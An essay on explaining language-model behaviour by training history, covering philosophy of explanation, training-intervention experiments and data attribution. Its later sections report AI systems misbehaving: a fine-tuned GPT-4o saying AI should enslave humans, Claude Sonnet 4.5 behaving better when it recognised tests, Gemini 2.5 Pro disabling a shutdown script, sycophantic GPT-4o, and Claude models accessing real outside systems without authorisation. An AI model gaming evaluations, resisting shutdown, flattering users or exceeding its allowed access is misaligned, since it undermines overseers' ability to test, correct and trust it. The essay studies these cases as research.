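Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes how biologists ruled out a story of this kind. The tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird, lays eggs with markings that differ from one female to the next. Naturalists assumed that the markings were camouflage, but Charles Swynnerton suggested that they help a bird recognise its own eggs and reject those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Several kinds of evidence now support him. Species that such parasites favour have more individually distinctive egg markings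 than other nesting birds. The markings are more elaborate in Africa and Australia, where parasitism has a longer history, than in Europe. When a host species spreads to an island without parasites, its eggs gradually lose their markings.

The last two findings are about change over time, and Saphra wants more such evidence about neural networks. A researcher can check whether a structure and an ability appear together during training, or intervene in training so that the structure appears earlier or not at all.

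In her essay in The Gradient, she accepts that studying the finished model is enough to find which inputs activate a neuron, and that watching training cannot replace interventions. She recommends repeating any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints, which takes little effort.

Biderman and colleagues make a more ambitious case, complaining that developers "fix it in post", a film-making phrase for leaving problems to the editing stage. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to some prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model as biased as before.

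They want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, because an answer about the training process applies to every model the process produces, not just to one set of weights. They propose three abilities as signs that researchers are beginning to understand training, each harder than the one before:

- *Predicting*: forecasting a property of a model before its training ends, and ideally before it begins
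- *Intervening*: noticing that training is going wrong and redirecting it while it is still under way
- *Designing*: choosing the properties in advance and building a procedure that reliably produces them.

A developer might forecast how much a new reward signal will increase flattery, change the signal during training when checkpoints start to flatter, or devise a training recipe that produces frank chatbots every time. Researchers are a long way from devising such reliable recipes, even for simpler properties. Suppose a developer wants the share of women in an image generator's pictures of each profession to match the real share. Matching the share in the training images isn't enough, and Biderman and colleagues say that no current training method does this.

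They regard the three abilities as necessary but not sufficient for understanding. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good recipe by trying thousands, without knowing why either worked.

"Necessary" is right for a theory of training but too strong for an explanation of one model. Scriven, in *Explanation in the Biological Sciences*, points out that we can sometimes be certain what caused an event we could not have predicted. Radiation sometimes produces a mutation that survives, but on any given occasion it probably won't. In the same way, a batch of data could be the cause of a model's odd behaviour even if most such batches do no harm.

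Trott, who agrees with much of this, treats training history as one source of evidence among several. He advocates pluralism about explanations because he thinks it is too early to be confident about the right level of analysis. In his view, researchers should state what they want to explain and then combine findings about behaviour, mechanism and training that support each other. He calls the study of development "by no means a panacea". For example, a component that changes just as an ability appears may not be responsible for it, and researchers still have to switch the component off to find out.

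### The final-weights objection

A sceptic could object that all of this history is beside the point. Nobody quoted here makes the argument in exactly this form, but it has some force:

1. A model's weights and its input fix the probability of every possible output.
2. Training affects the output only by way of the weights.
3. If something makes no further difference once other facts are known, it adds nothing to an explanation that includes those facts.
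4. So once we know the weights and the input, the training history adds nothing to the explanation of the output.

The first premise is true if "input" covers everything the model receives, including any hidden instructions and stored notes about the user. The second is true as well. In the language of probability, the weights "screen off" the history:

P(output | weights, input, history) = P(output | weights, input)

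The third premise fails because it would rule out nearly every explanation we give. Lewis mentions that the causal history of the crash includes the car's position and velocity a split second before the impact. Given those, the ice and the drink make no further difference to whether the car hits something, but they still explain why it crashed. Mechanists should be especially wary of the premise, because the activations in a network's last layer, together with the weights that turn them into outputs, fix the probabilities for the next token. The premise would therefore make every earlier circuit, and even the user's message, irrelevant to explaining those probabilities.

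The sceptic could still argue, correctly, that anyone who can run the model on a message learns nothing more about its reply to that message by reading the training records. Evidence from the model itself should therefore outweigh the training records if the two conflict. For example, if the rewards favoured flattery but thorough tests and a good circuit analysis find none, the model probably doesn't flatter.

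Someone can have a model's weights without knowing what the model will do in every conversation. Suppose the training data contained a thousand examples in which the phrase "Tuesday soup" came before a false answer. Someone with the weights could type the phrase and get a false answer, but would have no reason to try it unless they had seen the training data.

### Two models with identical weights

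In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described a thought experiment that separates questions that depend on history from those that don't. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, known as Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and seems to greet his friends. Davidson denied that it could recognise them, because it had never met them.

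Two chatbots could have exactly the same weights but different histories. A company might have trained one in the usual way, using thumbs-up ratings, while somebody produced the other by typing digits at random. Both models would call the soup plan brilliant. If the typist had copied the numbers from the first model, its training would be part of the second model's history too. With a billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of matching them all by random typing is 1 in 2 to the power of 16 billion, and that power of 2 has about 4.8 billion digits.

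| Question | Trained model | Typed model |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it call this plan brilliant? | The message activated circuits that favour praise | The same |
| Why does it tend to flatter? | It has those circuits, because of its training | It has those circuits, by coincidence |
| Why did training produce the tendency? | Ratings rewarded agreement | Nobody trained it |
| Why do models of this kind flatter? | Their training has something in common | It belongs to no such kind |

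The objection is strongest on the first question. The same circuit diagram is correct for both models, and the same changes to the message would have produced a cooler reply from either. The soup seller has equal reason to distrust both models.

The second question has two good answers. In Lewis's example, Walt is immune to smallpox because he has antibodies. We can explain his immunity by identifying the antibodies, by saying how he came to have them, or both. For the chatbots, the first kind of answer is the same but the second differs. Lewis counts even "coincidence" as real information, since we learn from it that a certain kind of cause was absent.

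The objection doesn't apply to the other two questions, because knowing the final weights doesn't answer them. Scriven made this point about reductionism in biology. A lower-level explanation can be correct and still not help someone who asked for a history, such as how mammals developed.

Davidson's verdict on Swampman would also affect psychological explanations of chatbots. If having thoughts requires the right kind of past, then "it believes the plan is good" could be true of the trained model but not of the typed one, even though their replies are identical. Many philosophers reject that verdict, and it is unclear whether even the trained model has beliefs.

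### Functions and leftovers

The typed model also helps clarify what a component is for. Philosophers of biology use "function" in two main ways. On one account, a part's function is what it contributes to the system now. On the other, it is the effect that led natural selection to keep the part, so the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise. Pride-detecting neurons make the same contribution in the trained and typed models, but only in the trained model could they be there because of that contribution.

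Calling a component a leftover also implies both that it does nothing useful now and that it once did. The first claim can be determined from the final weights, but the second is about the past. Nothing in the typed model is a leftover, even if some of its neurons do nothing useful.

Someone who wants to know how a model will behave needs only the first claim. Saphra replies that the finished model can be misleading about it. If a network relied on certain components early in training and later developed a better method, the rest of the network may have adjusted to the old components' noise, so that switching them off harms performance. A researcher who saw this would conclude that the model still relies on the old method. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra gives a similar warning about neurons that seem to control a model's French.

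This is a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that history is necessary. A complete enough analysis of the finished network would reveal that the other components were only cancelling noise. Such analyses are rare, though, and comparing a few checkpoints may reveal the mistake with much less work.

The network may also have needed a component during training that it no longer uses, as a bridge needs scaffolding only during construction. Switching the component off after training would have no effect, so a researcher might call it unimportant. That would be correct about the model's present behaviour, but a developer who then prevented the next model from forming the component would be making an expensive mistake, because that model might not reach the same final state.

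### One training run or many

"Training history" can mean what happened in one run or what generally happens when developers train models in a certain way, and claims about the two need different evidence.

The philosopher Carol Cleland argues that scientists who study single past events typically propose several rival histories and then search for a "smoking gun", a trace that one history explains much better than the others. For example, a layer of iridium, which is rare in the Earth's crust, and quartz deformed by a violent shock convinced geologists that an asteroid struck the Earth at the time the dinosaurs died out. Cleland thinks this method works because events tend to leave many traces, and a few traces are enough to identify an event.

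A finished model is not a fully reliable record of its training, because later training overwrites the effects of earlier training. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models progressively forget early data unless it is repeated. Developers can make up for this by saving checkpoints and records during training, but outsiders usually have neither. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies seldom share intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

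Researchers who do have access can do something no historian can, which is to run the past again with one thing changed. Suppose a developer trains chatbots with 100 random seeds, using each seed twice, once with the thumbs-up signal and once without. The numbers are invented:

| | Flatter | Don't flatter |
|---|---|---|
| With the signal | 90 | 10 |
| Without the signal | 20 | 80 |

These totals support the prediction that if the developer uses the same recipe with the signal and a new seed, the model will probably flatter. The history of a single flattering model, however detailed, would not support this prediction, because it is compatible with a flattery rate of 90% or of 1%.

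At most 20 of the 90 models would have flattered without the signal, so the signal made the difference in at least 70 of them, or 78%. For a particular model, the developer can get a more definite answer by checking its twin with the same seed. If the twin doesn't flatter, the signal made the difference.

Asking why one seed led to flattery and another didn't is less rewarding. Lewis argued that when an outcome is truly a matter of chance, nothing explains why it happened *rather than* the alternative. Random seeds aren't random in this sense, since the same seed gives nearly the same run again. The question therefore has an answer, but if the answer is that seed 41 put the examples in an unlucky order, it may not help predict what seed 42 will do.

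A regularity across runs can still leave us like Dray's driver, who knows that leaks lead to engine seizures but not why. This matters most when conditions change. If the next chatbot is for accountants, the developer cannot assume that nine runs in ten will still produce flattery. Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* suggests that explanations are tools for generating new predictions, and an account of how the signal led to flattery would help the developer make one. If the signal led to flattery because the original users gave a thumbs-up to agreement, and accountants give theirs to corrections, the same signal should produce a blunter chatbot.

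## Experiments that explain behaviour by training

Researchers have rerun training with one thing changed, mostly for models far smaller than GPT-4o. Several of the results corrected explanations that had seemed convincing from studying the finished network.

### Neurons that prefer one kind of picture

Networks that classify pictures often contain class-selective neurons, which respond much more to one class, such as dogs, than to the others. Researchers have often pointed to these neurons to explain what a network is doing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need them. They measured each neuron's preference with an index:

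selectivity = (average activation for favourite class − average for other classes) ÷ (sum of the two averages)

A neuron with an average activation of 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1) ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds only to dogs scores 1.

Switching off selective neurons in a finished network can't show whether the network had to learn them in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training loss:

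loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. In a ResNet18 network, a mild penalty cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy on new pictures from 51.57% to 53.60%. A strong reward lowered accuracy to about 25%.

Biderman and colleagues cite this study as showing that selective neurons damage performance. The study found this in ResNet18, but in its other two networks most of the selectivity was merely unnecessary. One of them lost only about 2% in accuracy when its selectivity fell almost to zero.

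*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examines why networks develop selective neurons if they don't need them. It follows a larger network, ResNet-50, over repeated passes through its training images. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass and then fell over the next few, though not to zero. Switching off the most selective neurons also did more damage in this early period than later.

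The researchers then applied a very strong penalty (α = −20) to these layers, starting at different times. Applying it from the beginning kept accuracy well below normal for as long as the penalty lasted, but the penalty made little difference if they started it even one pass later. It covered nearly the whole run in both cases, so the harm must come from its effect in the first pass.

This doesn't contradict the earlier study, which got its best result with a far milder penalty. Ranadive and colleagues also found that a mild penalty did little harm, even from the start. Together, the two studies suggest that most selective neurons in the early and middle layers are left over from the start of training. (In the last layers, which have to separate the classes, they stay important throughout.)

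It is less clear that early selectivity itself helps the network learn. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that later layers use it as a crude shortcut, but they don't know the mechanism. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first few passes also hurt accuracy, so some of the harm might come from putting any strong pressure on a network that has barely begun to learn. If the researchers lifted the penalty on selectivity after a few passes, the network slowly recovered over 20 or more passes.

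### Delaying grammar in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, ran a similar experiment on BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. To guess "soup" in "the cook stirs hot soup", it helps to look at "stirs" and "hot", the words with a direct grammatical link to it. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in links like these, a pattern Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention structure.

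In all three ordinary training runs, the structure appeared suddenly, and BERT's score on a grammar test began to climb soon afterwards. The test consists of pairs of sentences, and BERT gets a point when it gives the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The timing suggests that grammar depends on the structure. But among models trained with different random seeds, those with more of the structure were no better at language tasks.

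To find out whether the link was causal, they added a term to the loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × attention to grammatically linked words

A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives average results after 100,000 training steps.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
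| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

When the structure was suppressed, the sudden rise in the grammar score never came, which is good evidence that the original timing was no coincidence. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. "Necessary" is too strong for grammar as a whole, since the model still scored 67% without the structure, well above chance, and they accept that it eventually finds other ways to represent some grammar. Having more of the structure than usual didn't improve the grammar score and made the loss much worse.

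The model in the third row still lacked the structure when the researchers tested it, so its low score doesn't show whether BERT needs the structure to *learn* grammar or only to *use* it. The runs with temporary suppression give more evidence about the effect of training history. When the researchers removed the penalty after 3,000 steps, the structure appeared strongly and the model did slightly better than normal, although this advantage faded with longer training. When they removed it much later, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never happened. Once the penalty was gone, these models had the same objective as ordinary BERT, so the difference had to come from their earlier training.

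The models turned out worst when the penalty was lifted at around 6,000 steps, just as the suppressed models were learning some alternative strategy. Examining a finished copy of BERT could not have revealed this.

### Induction heads and their successors

Induction heads help a model continue a pattern it has already seen, such as "Mrs Okafor". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain that this takes two heads in different layers. One head records, at each token, which token came before it. The other, the induction head, uses those records to find a token that followed "Mrs" and copies it.

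Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models during training. To measure how much a model gains from earlier text, they compared its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. In every model with more than one layer, this gain grew sharply during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. Barez and colleagues place this period at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens.

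Olsson and colleagues then changed the network's design so that each token automatically carried some information about the one before it, which allowed a single layer to form induction heads. With this change, one-layer models, which normally never show the sharp improvement, did show it, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small models, switching off induction heads also removed much of the improvement. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational, and they described it that way.

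Yin and Steinhardt (2025) returned to the question in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters and a different measure. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task and checked whether it could do an eleventh. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose activations encode the task, such as "give the opposite of this word".

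Some heads score highly as both types, so the researchers left those on when switching off either group. In models with more than a billion parameters, switching off the remaining induction heads did about as little harm to the models' ability to learn a task from examples as switching off random heads, while switching off the remaining function vector heads did a lot. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. The original finding therefore largely holds for the ability they measured, but not for learning a task from examples.

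In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Accuracy on the worked-example tasks began to rise when the induction heads appeared, so anyone relying on timing alone would have attributed the improvement to the wrong heads.

Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, and look less like induction heads as their attention spreads out. A good test would be to remove induction heads during training and check whether function vector heads still form, similar to what Chen and colleagues did with BERT. Yin and Steinhardt leave this to future work.

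Biderman and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt's study for the claim that models rely less on induction heads as they memorise tasks in their weights. Yin and Steinhardt found that another kind of head takes over from induction heads, but they did not measure memorisation.

Other researchers have asked why induction heads form. Barez and colleagues describe experiments with artificial data in which models learned from their context only if items came in bursts and many of them were rare. When the items were common and evenly spread, the models stored the answers in their weights.

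Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived mathematically how long an induction head takes to emerge in a simplified transformer trained on a simplified task. For long contexts, this time grows roughly with the square of the context length. They also proved that the weights stay within a 19-dimensional space during training, and found by experiment that 3 of those dimensions account for the head's emergence. This explanation is historical because it concerns how training produces the head, and it is as quantitative as anything in learning mechanics. Large language models may not follow the same rule.

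### The crowd at step 1,000

Timing is especially weak evidence of cause in the Pythia models because so much changes at once. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed individual features through training, using a variant of the sparse autoencoder that reads 32 checkpoints together. Most features that were not already present in the random starting weights began to form at around step 1,000. Previous-token heads and induction heads also emerge at about that point. If an ability appears then too, its timing can't show which of these changes explains it.

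Trott ran into this problem when studying how Pythia models distinguish the meanings of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". This ability also began to appear at around step 1,000, just as certain heads started to attend from "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning. Trott and a colleague therefore switched off those heads at each checkpoint. This had no effect before the ability appeared. Afterwards, it reduced the ability more than switching off random heads did. Some of the ability always remained, especially in larger models, which have more backup heads.

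When something appears in training also depends on what researchers measure. Ge and colleagues found that features for induction mostly emerged between steps 10,000 and 100,000, long after the heads that Yin and Steinhardt tracked. They also found that more complex features tended to peak later. This tendency was loose, since the correlation of 0.31 means that timing and complexity share only about a tenth of their variation. A model's ability can also change suddenly without a sudden change in any of its parts. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which many heads developed gradually and their combined effect produced the jump.

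### Which training examples were responsible?

All these experiments change something about training as a whole, whereas data attribution is about particular examples. One approach, the influence function, estimates how a model would change if one example had counted for slightly more. Barez and colleagues derive it as follows:

1. Assume that training has found weights at which the average loss is at a minimum.
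2. Add a small amount, ε, of one example's loss to the average. The minimum moves slightly.
3. The weights move by about −ε × H⁻¹ × *g*. Here *g* is the gradient of the example's loss, and H (the Hessian) is a table showing how each slope of the average loss changes as each weight changes.
4. Multiply by the gradient of the behaviour of interest, such as the probability of the word "brilliant", to find how much the behaviour changes.

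The result, per unit of ε, is the example's influence:

influence = −(gradient of behaviour) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of example's loss)

Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, which is the amount of praise it gives to every business plan. It is trained on three examples, with praise levels of 1, 2 and 6, and its loss on each is half the squared difference between *w* and that example's praise level. Training sets *w* to the average, 3. How much did the third example contribute?

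Here H is 1 and *g* is 3 − 6 = −3. Removing one of the three examples corresponds to an ε of −1/3, so the influence function predicts that *w* will change by −(−1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1, from 3 to 2. Retraining on the other two examples actually lowers *w* to 1.5. The predicted change has the right direction but only two-thirds of the right size, because the formula is exact only for tiny changes. With 1,000 examples, the same calculation would be off by only 0.1%.

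#### Errors and costs

The formula has worse problems with real networks, because developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum and H often can't be inverted reliably. Barez and colleagues report that the original formula performs poorly in practice. A common repair replaces H with a better-behaved matrix and adds a small constant to its diagonal. The repaired formula estimates what the model would become if the example counted a little more while the model's other predictions and its weights stayed close to what they are now, rather than what retraining would produce.

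The table is also enormous. A single layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its part of the table has about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ entries. A popular approximation treats the layer's inputs as independent of the gradients that reach its outputs, which replaces that part with two smaller tables totalling 32 million entries. This makes the calculation feasible for models with billions of parameters but introduces another error. The researcher still needs a gradient for every training example under consideration, and each takes about as much computation as training on that example once.

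Influence functions can find examples that a text search would miss. Barez and colleagues used them to look for the training text that most influenced a model's Chinese translation of a paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog. One result was an English passage about a singer's career, with a Chinese translation after each sentence. The passage has nothing to do with dogs, but it plausibly helped teach the model to translate. However, a high-ranking example is not necessarily the main cause, since even the top ten examples together could account for a tiny share of the behaviour.

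#### Two questions about one example

Suppose an example of lavish praise happened to come near the end of a chatbot's training, and raised the probability of "brilliant" from 40% to 45%. If the developer shuffled the data and trained again many times, the example would usually come earlier, and later training would wear away most of its effect. Leaving it out might then lower the probability by only half a percentage point on average. (These numbers are invented.)

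The right answer is half a point for a developer deciding whether to keep the example in the training recipe, but five points for someone asking how much the example affected this particular chatbot.

Different methods suit different questions. To estimate the effect on a recipe, researchers can train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a regression that predicts the behaviour from which examples each model saw. This is expensive, though a cheaper method called TRAK gets comparable results from a few models. For one particular run, a method called TracIn uses saved checkpoints:

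influence = sum over checkpoints of (step size × training example's gradient · test example's gradient)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. If the total is positive, training on the first example tended to lower the loss on the second. TracIn does not use H, but it also does not account for what happened between checkpoints. Scoring all the data at ten checkpoints takes about ten times as much computing as one pass through training.

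The effect of a training example can also depend on what else is in the data, so researchers can't always add effects up, and scoring each example on its own would miss these interactions. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which adding one person's personal information to the training data increased the model's memorisation of other people's by a factor of about 7.5. Deleting information could also increase memorisation of what remained.

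### Bad code and bad characters

In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. The fine-tuned model behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model almost never gave such answers.

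Betley's team also trained comparison models. The one trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Another was trained on the same kind of insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, and it did not become broadly misaligned either. The insecure code alone therefore can't be the cause. The misalignment depends on the examples showing an assistant secretly harming the people it works for. This historical explanation is well tested and does not refer to anything inside the model.

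A team at OpenAI compared models' internal features before and after this kind of fine-tuning and found several that became more active in misaligned models. The most important one responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing its activation made a normal model misaligned, and decreasing it improved a misaligned one. Barez and colleagues add that such features could sometimes reveal misalignment before behavioural tests did.

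The two accounts are compatible, but they answer different questions:

| Question | Training account | Feature account |
|---|---|---|
| Would insecure code with an innocent purpose have the same effect? | No | No prediction until someone trains the model and measures the feature |
| Would suppressing this feature improve the model's answers? | No prediction | Yes |
| Why does bad code affect answers about other subjects? | No answer, beyond the fact that it does | The same feature influences answers on many subjects |
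| Why did the feature become more active? | The examples show an assistant harming its users | No answer |

A developer choosing data for the next model needs the training account, while the feature account is more useful to someone repairing an existing model. Neither explains why GPT-4o had a feature for dubious characters. Presumably it learned the feature from the many such characters in its original training text, which would be another historical explanation.

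Researchers can also use a model's internals to predict how training will change it. "Persona Vectors" describes directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy. Before fine-tuning, a developer can measure how far each training example points along the sycophancy direction and flag those likely to make the model flatter people. Shifts along these directions during fine-tuning also correlate strongly with changes in the corresponding traits. A developer could have used the sycophancy direction to screen highly rated answers before rewarding a chatbot for them.

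#### A preference hidden in numbers

Reading the training data isn't always enough to find the cause of a model's behaviour. Alex Cloud and others told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%, although the numbers contained no reference to animals. This effect, which the researchers call subliminal learning, generally didn't occur when the two models had different starting points.

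This training data contains nothing about owls, so the correct historical explanation has to include which model generated the numbers and which weights the second model started from. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study that adds evidence from inside the models. It found that a small set of tokens carries the preference and that the transfer depends on the model's early layers.

### The price of rerunning history

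The largest models in most of these training studies have about 7 billion parameters. In one of the most ambitious reruns, Kyle O'Brien and others trained three models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, according to Barez and colleagues. They used different filters to remove text related to biological weapons. The filtered models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, which is strong evidence about where such knowledge comes from.

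Each of those models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Repeating the experiment on a model that took 10²⁵ operations would take about 440 times as much computation per run. A developer would also want to train each version with several seeds, and few companies would pay for that much computation to test a historical explanation.

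Smaller models are an imperfect substitute for larger ones. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, with 70 million parameters, induction heads and function vector heads mattered about equally for learning from examples, but this was not true of the larger models.

Researchers can use less compute by starting from a saved checkpoint and training two continuations that differ in one respect. If the checkpoint comes 90% of the way through training, each continuation takes a tenth of the compute of a full run, but the experiment can't test causes from before that point. The method suits behaviours that arise late in training. Emergent misalignment is relatively easy to study because the fine-tuning that causes it is short.

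Researchers would also like to use training histories to warn of a behaviour before it appears. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence so far is retrospective, as it was for the addition network.

Few outsiders can run these experiments. The Pythia models appear in so many of the studies largely because their developers released both the training data and the checkpoints. OpenAI has published the weights of its gpt-oss models, which are unusually hard to fine-tune into misbehaving, but Barez and colleagues note that it has not fully disclosed the training behind this resistance. No one outside the company can test its explanation of GPT-4o's flattery by retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal.

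## What makes an account acceptable for a given purpose

An update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update before publishing an explanation of the flattery. To withdraw it, the company only had to know that the problem had started with the update.

Pragmatists about explanation think an explanation is good or bad relative to a question, an audience and a use. For a soup seller who wants to know whether to trust a chatbot's praise of a business plan, "it praises nearly everyone's plans" would be a sufficient answer. A developer choosing reward signals for the next model needs to know what in training produced the flattery. A regulator may want to know whether the developer could have noticed it sooner.

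The purpose of an explanation determines which facts it should include and in how much detail, but not whether it is true. A false explanation can reassure a user or satisfy a journalist, but it will mislead anyone who acts on it.

### Judging understanding by what it achieves

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made this view a research policy. Disappointed by reconstruction error as a measure of progress, the team proposed that researchers judge their understanding of models by success on proxy tasks. A proxy task is an objective task that researchers can attempt on today's models and that stands in for a larger goal, such as detecting scheming in future models. To check whether a task is suitable, researchers should ask whether success would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

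The team's main example is Anthropic's work on its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour, the measured rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model might have become better behaved, or it might have become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Both explanations fit the test results, but they predict different behaviour after release. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it while the model was running, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

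This very partial explanation identifies one internal cause of the good scores, but not how the model recognises a test, how that changes its behaviour, or how training led to either. It was still enough to show that the tests were partly measuring the wrong thing.

The 8% figure may be too low, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem and the model might misbehave more often if it never suspected a test. But pushing a model's activations in any direction can disturb the model, so comparisons with random directions matter here.

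The DeepMind team also uses explanations that don't depend on the model's internals. In one of its experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. This looks like a drive for self-preservation. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do, and hypothesized instead that the model sometimes prioritized the problems because it could not both finish them and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

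That explanation is qualitative and doesn't describe the model's internal parts, but the intervention supports it well. It applies to prompts that leave the priorities unclear, so it would not reassure someone who worries that a future model could understand its instructions perfectly and still try to keep running.

### Can usefulness stand in for understanding?

Critics of the policy think that a focus on tasks will displace work on understanding models. Research on a model's internals can show how the model works without improving its score on a task, or the reverse. Scores are easier to see, so they may determine which projects continue. Studying internals also takes more effort than rewriting a prompt, so it may compare poorly on scores even when it teaches researchers more.

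The natural language autoencoder, one of the critics' examples, uses a language model to describe another model's activations in words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and the tool can describe reasoning that the activations do not contain. It might therefore help an audit without explaining the model, or it might mislead the audit.

The DeepMind team replies that understanding can itself be the task. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues tried to discover it. A falsifiable prediction about a model can also serve as a task. These examples show that tasks and understanding are compatible, but they don't resolve the worry about which projects will survive, because that depends on how researchers and their employers behave.

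Others object that basic science cannot predict its benefits. Newton and Darwin could not have said what an understanding of motion or evolution would make possible, especially if they had considered only projects likely to be useful within ten years. The DeepMind team partly agrees. Its members differ on how much curiosity-driven research the field needs but accept that some researchers should do it. However, they expect too many to choose it because they enjoy it. In their own work, they try to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising.

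Newton and Darwin are a biased sample, because people remember the open-ended inquiries that succeeded. But interpretability has a modest success of its own. Working out how a tiny network adds modulo 113 solved no practical problem, yet it later helped researchers explain how networks multiply.

Success on a task also doesn't show which explanation is right. The direction that Anthropic subtracted might represent "this is a test", or something that usually accompanies tests, such as artificial-sounding text. The audit could work in either case, but a developer would need to know which the direction represents to predict how the model would treat a real customer whose messages sounded artificial.

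The DeepMind team similarly warns against relying too heavily on any one task. A lie detector that catches only models that openly write about their plan to lie could score very well and still miss a careful liar.

### A postmortem for flattery

OpenAI's account of its 2025 update is a qualitative historical explanation. Willison compared it to a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after a system fails. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and recent data. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more prone to flattery.

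The main evidence was that the previous version flattered people less, which does not show which change was responsible. To separate the effects of three changes, OpenAI would have to train a model for each of the eight possible combinations, preferably with several seeds each. It reported no such experiment. It also said it had seen memory worsen flattery in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

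If the changes produced flattery only in combination, none of them was the sole cause, and removing any one of them might have prevented it.

OpenAI also explained why it had released the model. Its standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release and trusted the positive results. This second explanation is about people and procedures rather than the model. It led OpenAI to promise that it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the numbers looked good.

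The postmortem doesn't explain how much each change contributed or what happened inside the model. OpenAI didn't need this information to withdraw the update, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to keep the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI considers that signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

### When a model's own account is misleading

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's first explanation was that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The evidence was that the models often wrote this in their chains of thought.

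Anthropic revised that explanation in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models said about their beliefs. The new explanation cites two psychological tendencies, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm). Anthropic based it mainly on what the models did and what they wrote in their chains of thought. It also asked the models follow-up questions, examined their activations, and replayed parts of the tests. In a replay, the researchers edited the record of a test, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its actions changed. Anthropic trusted the chains of thought and the answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, although both depend on the model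 reporting its reasons honestly.

The replays helped distinguish models that had done similar things for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic added different kinds of evidence to the record and measured how often the model went on to interact with the company's system, even if it only read pages.

| Change to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 interacted with the real system |
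|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A direct note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

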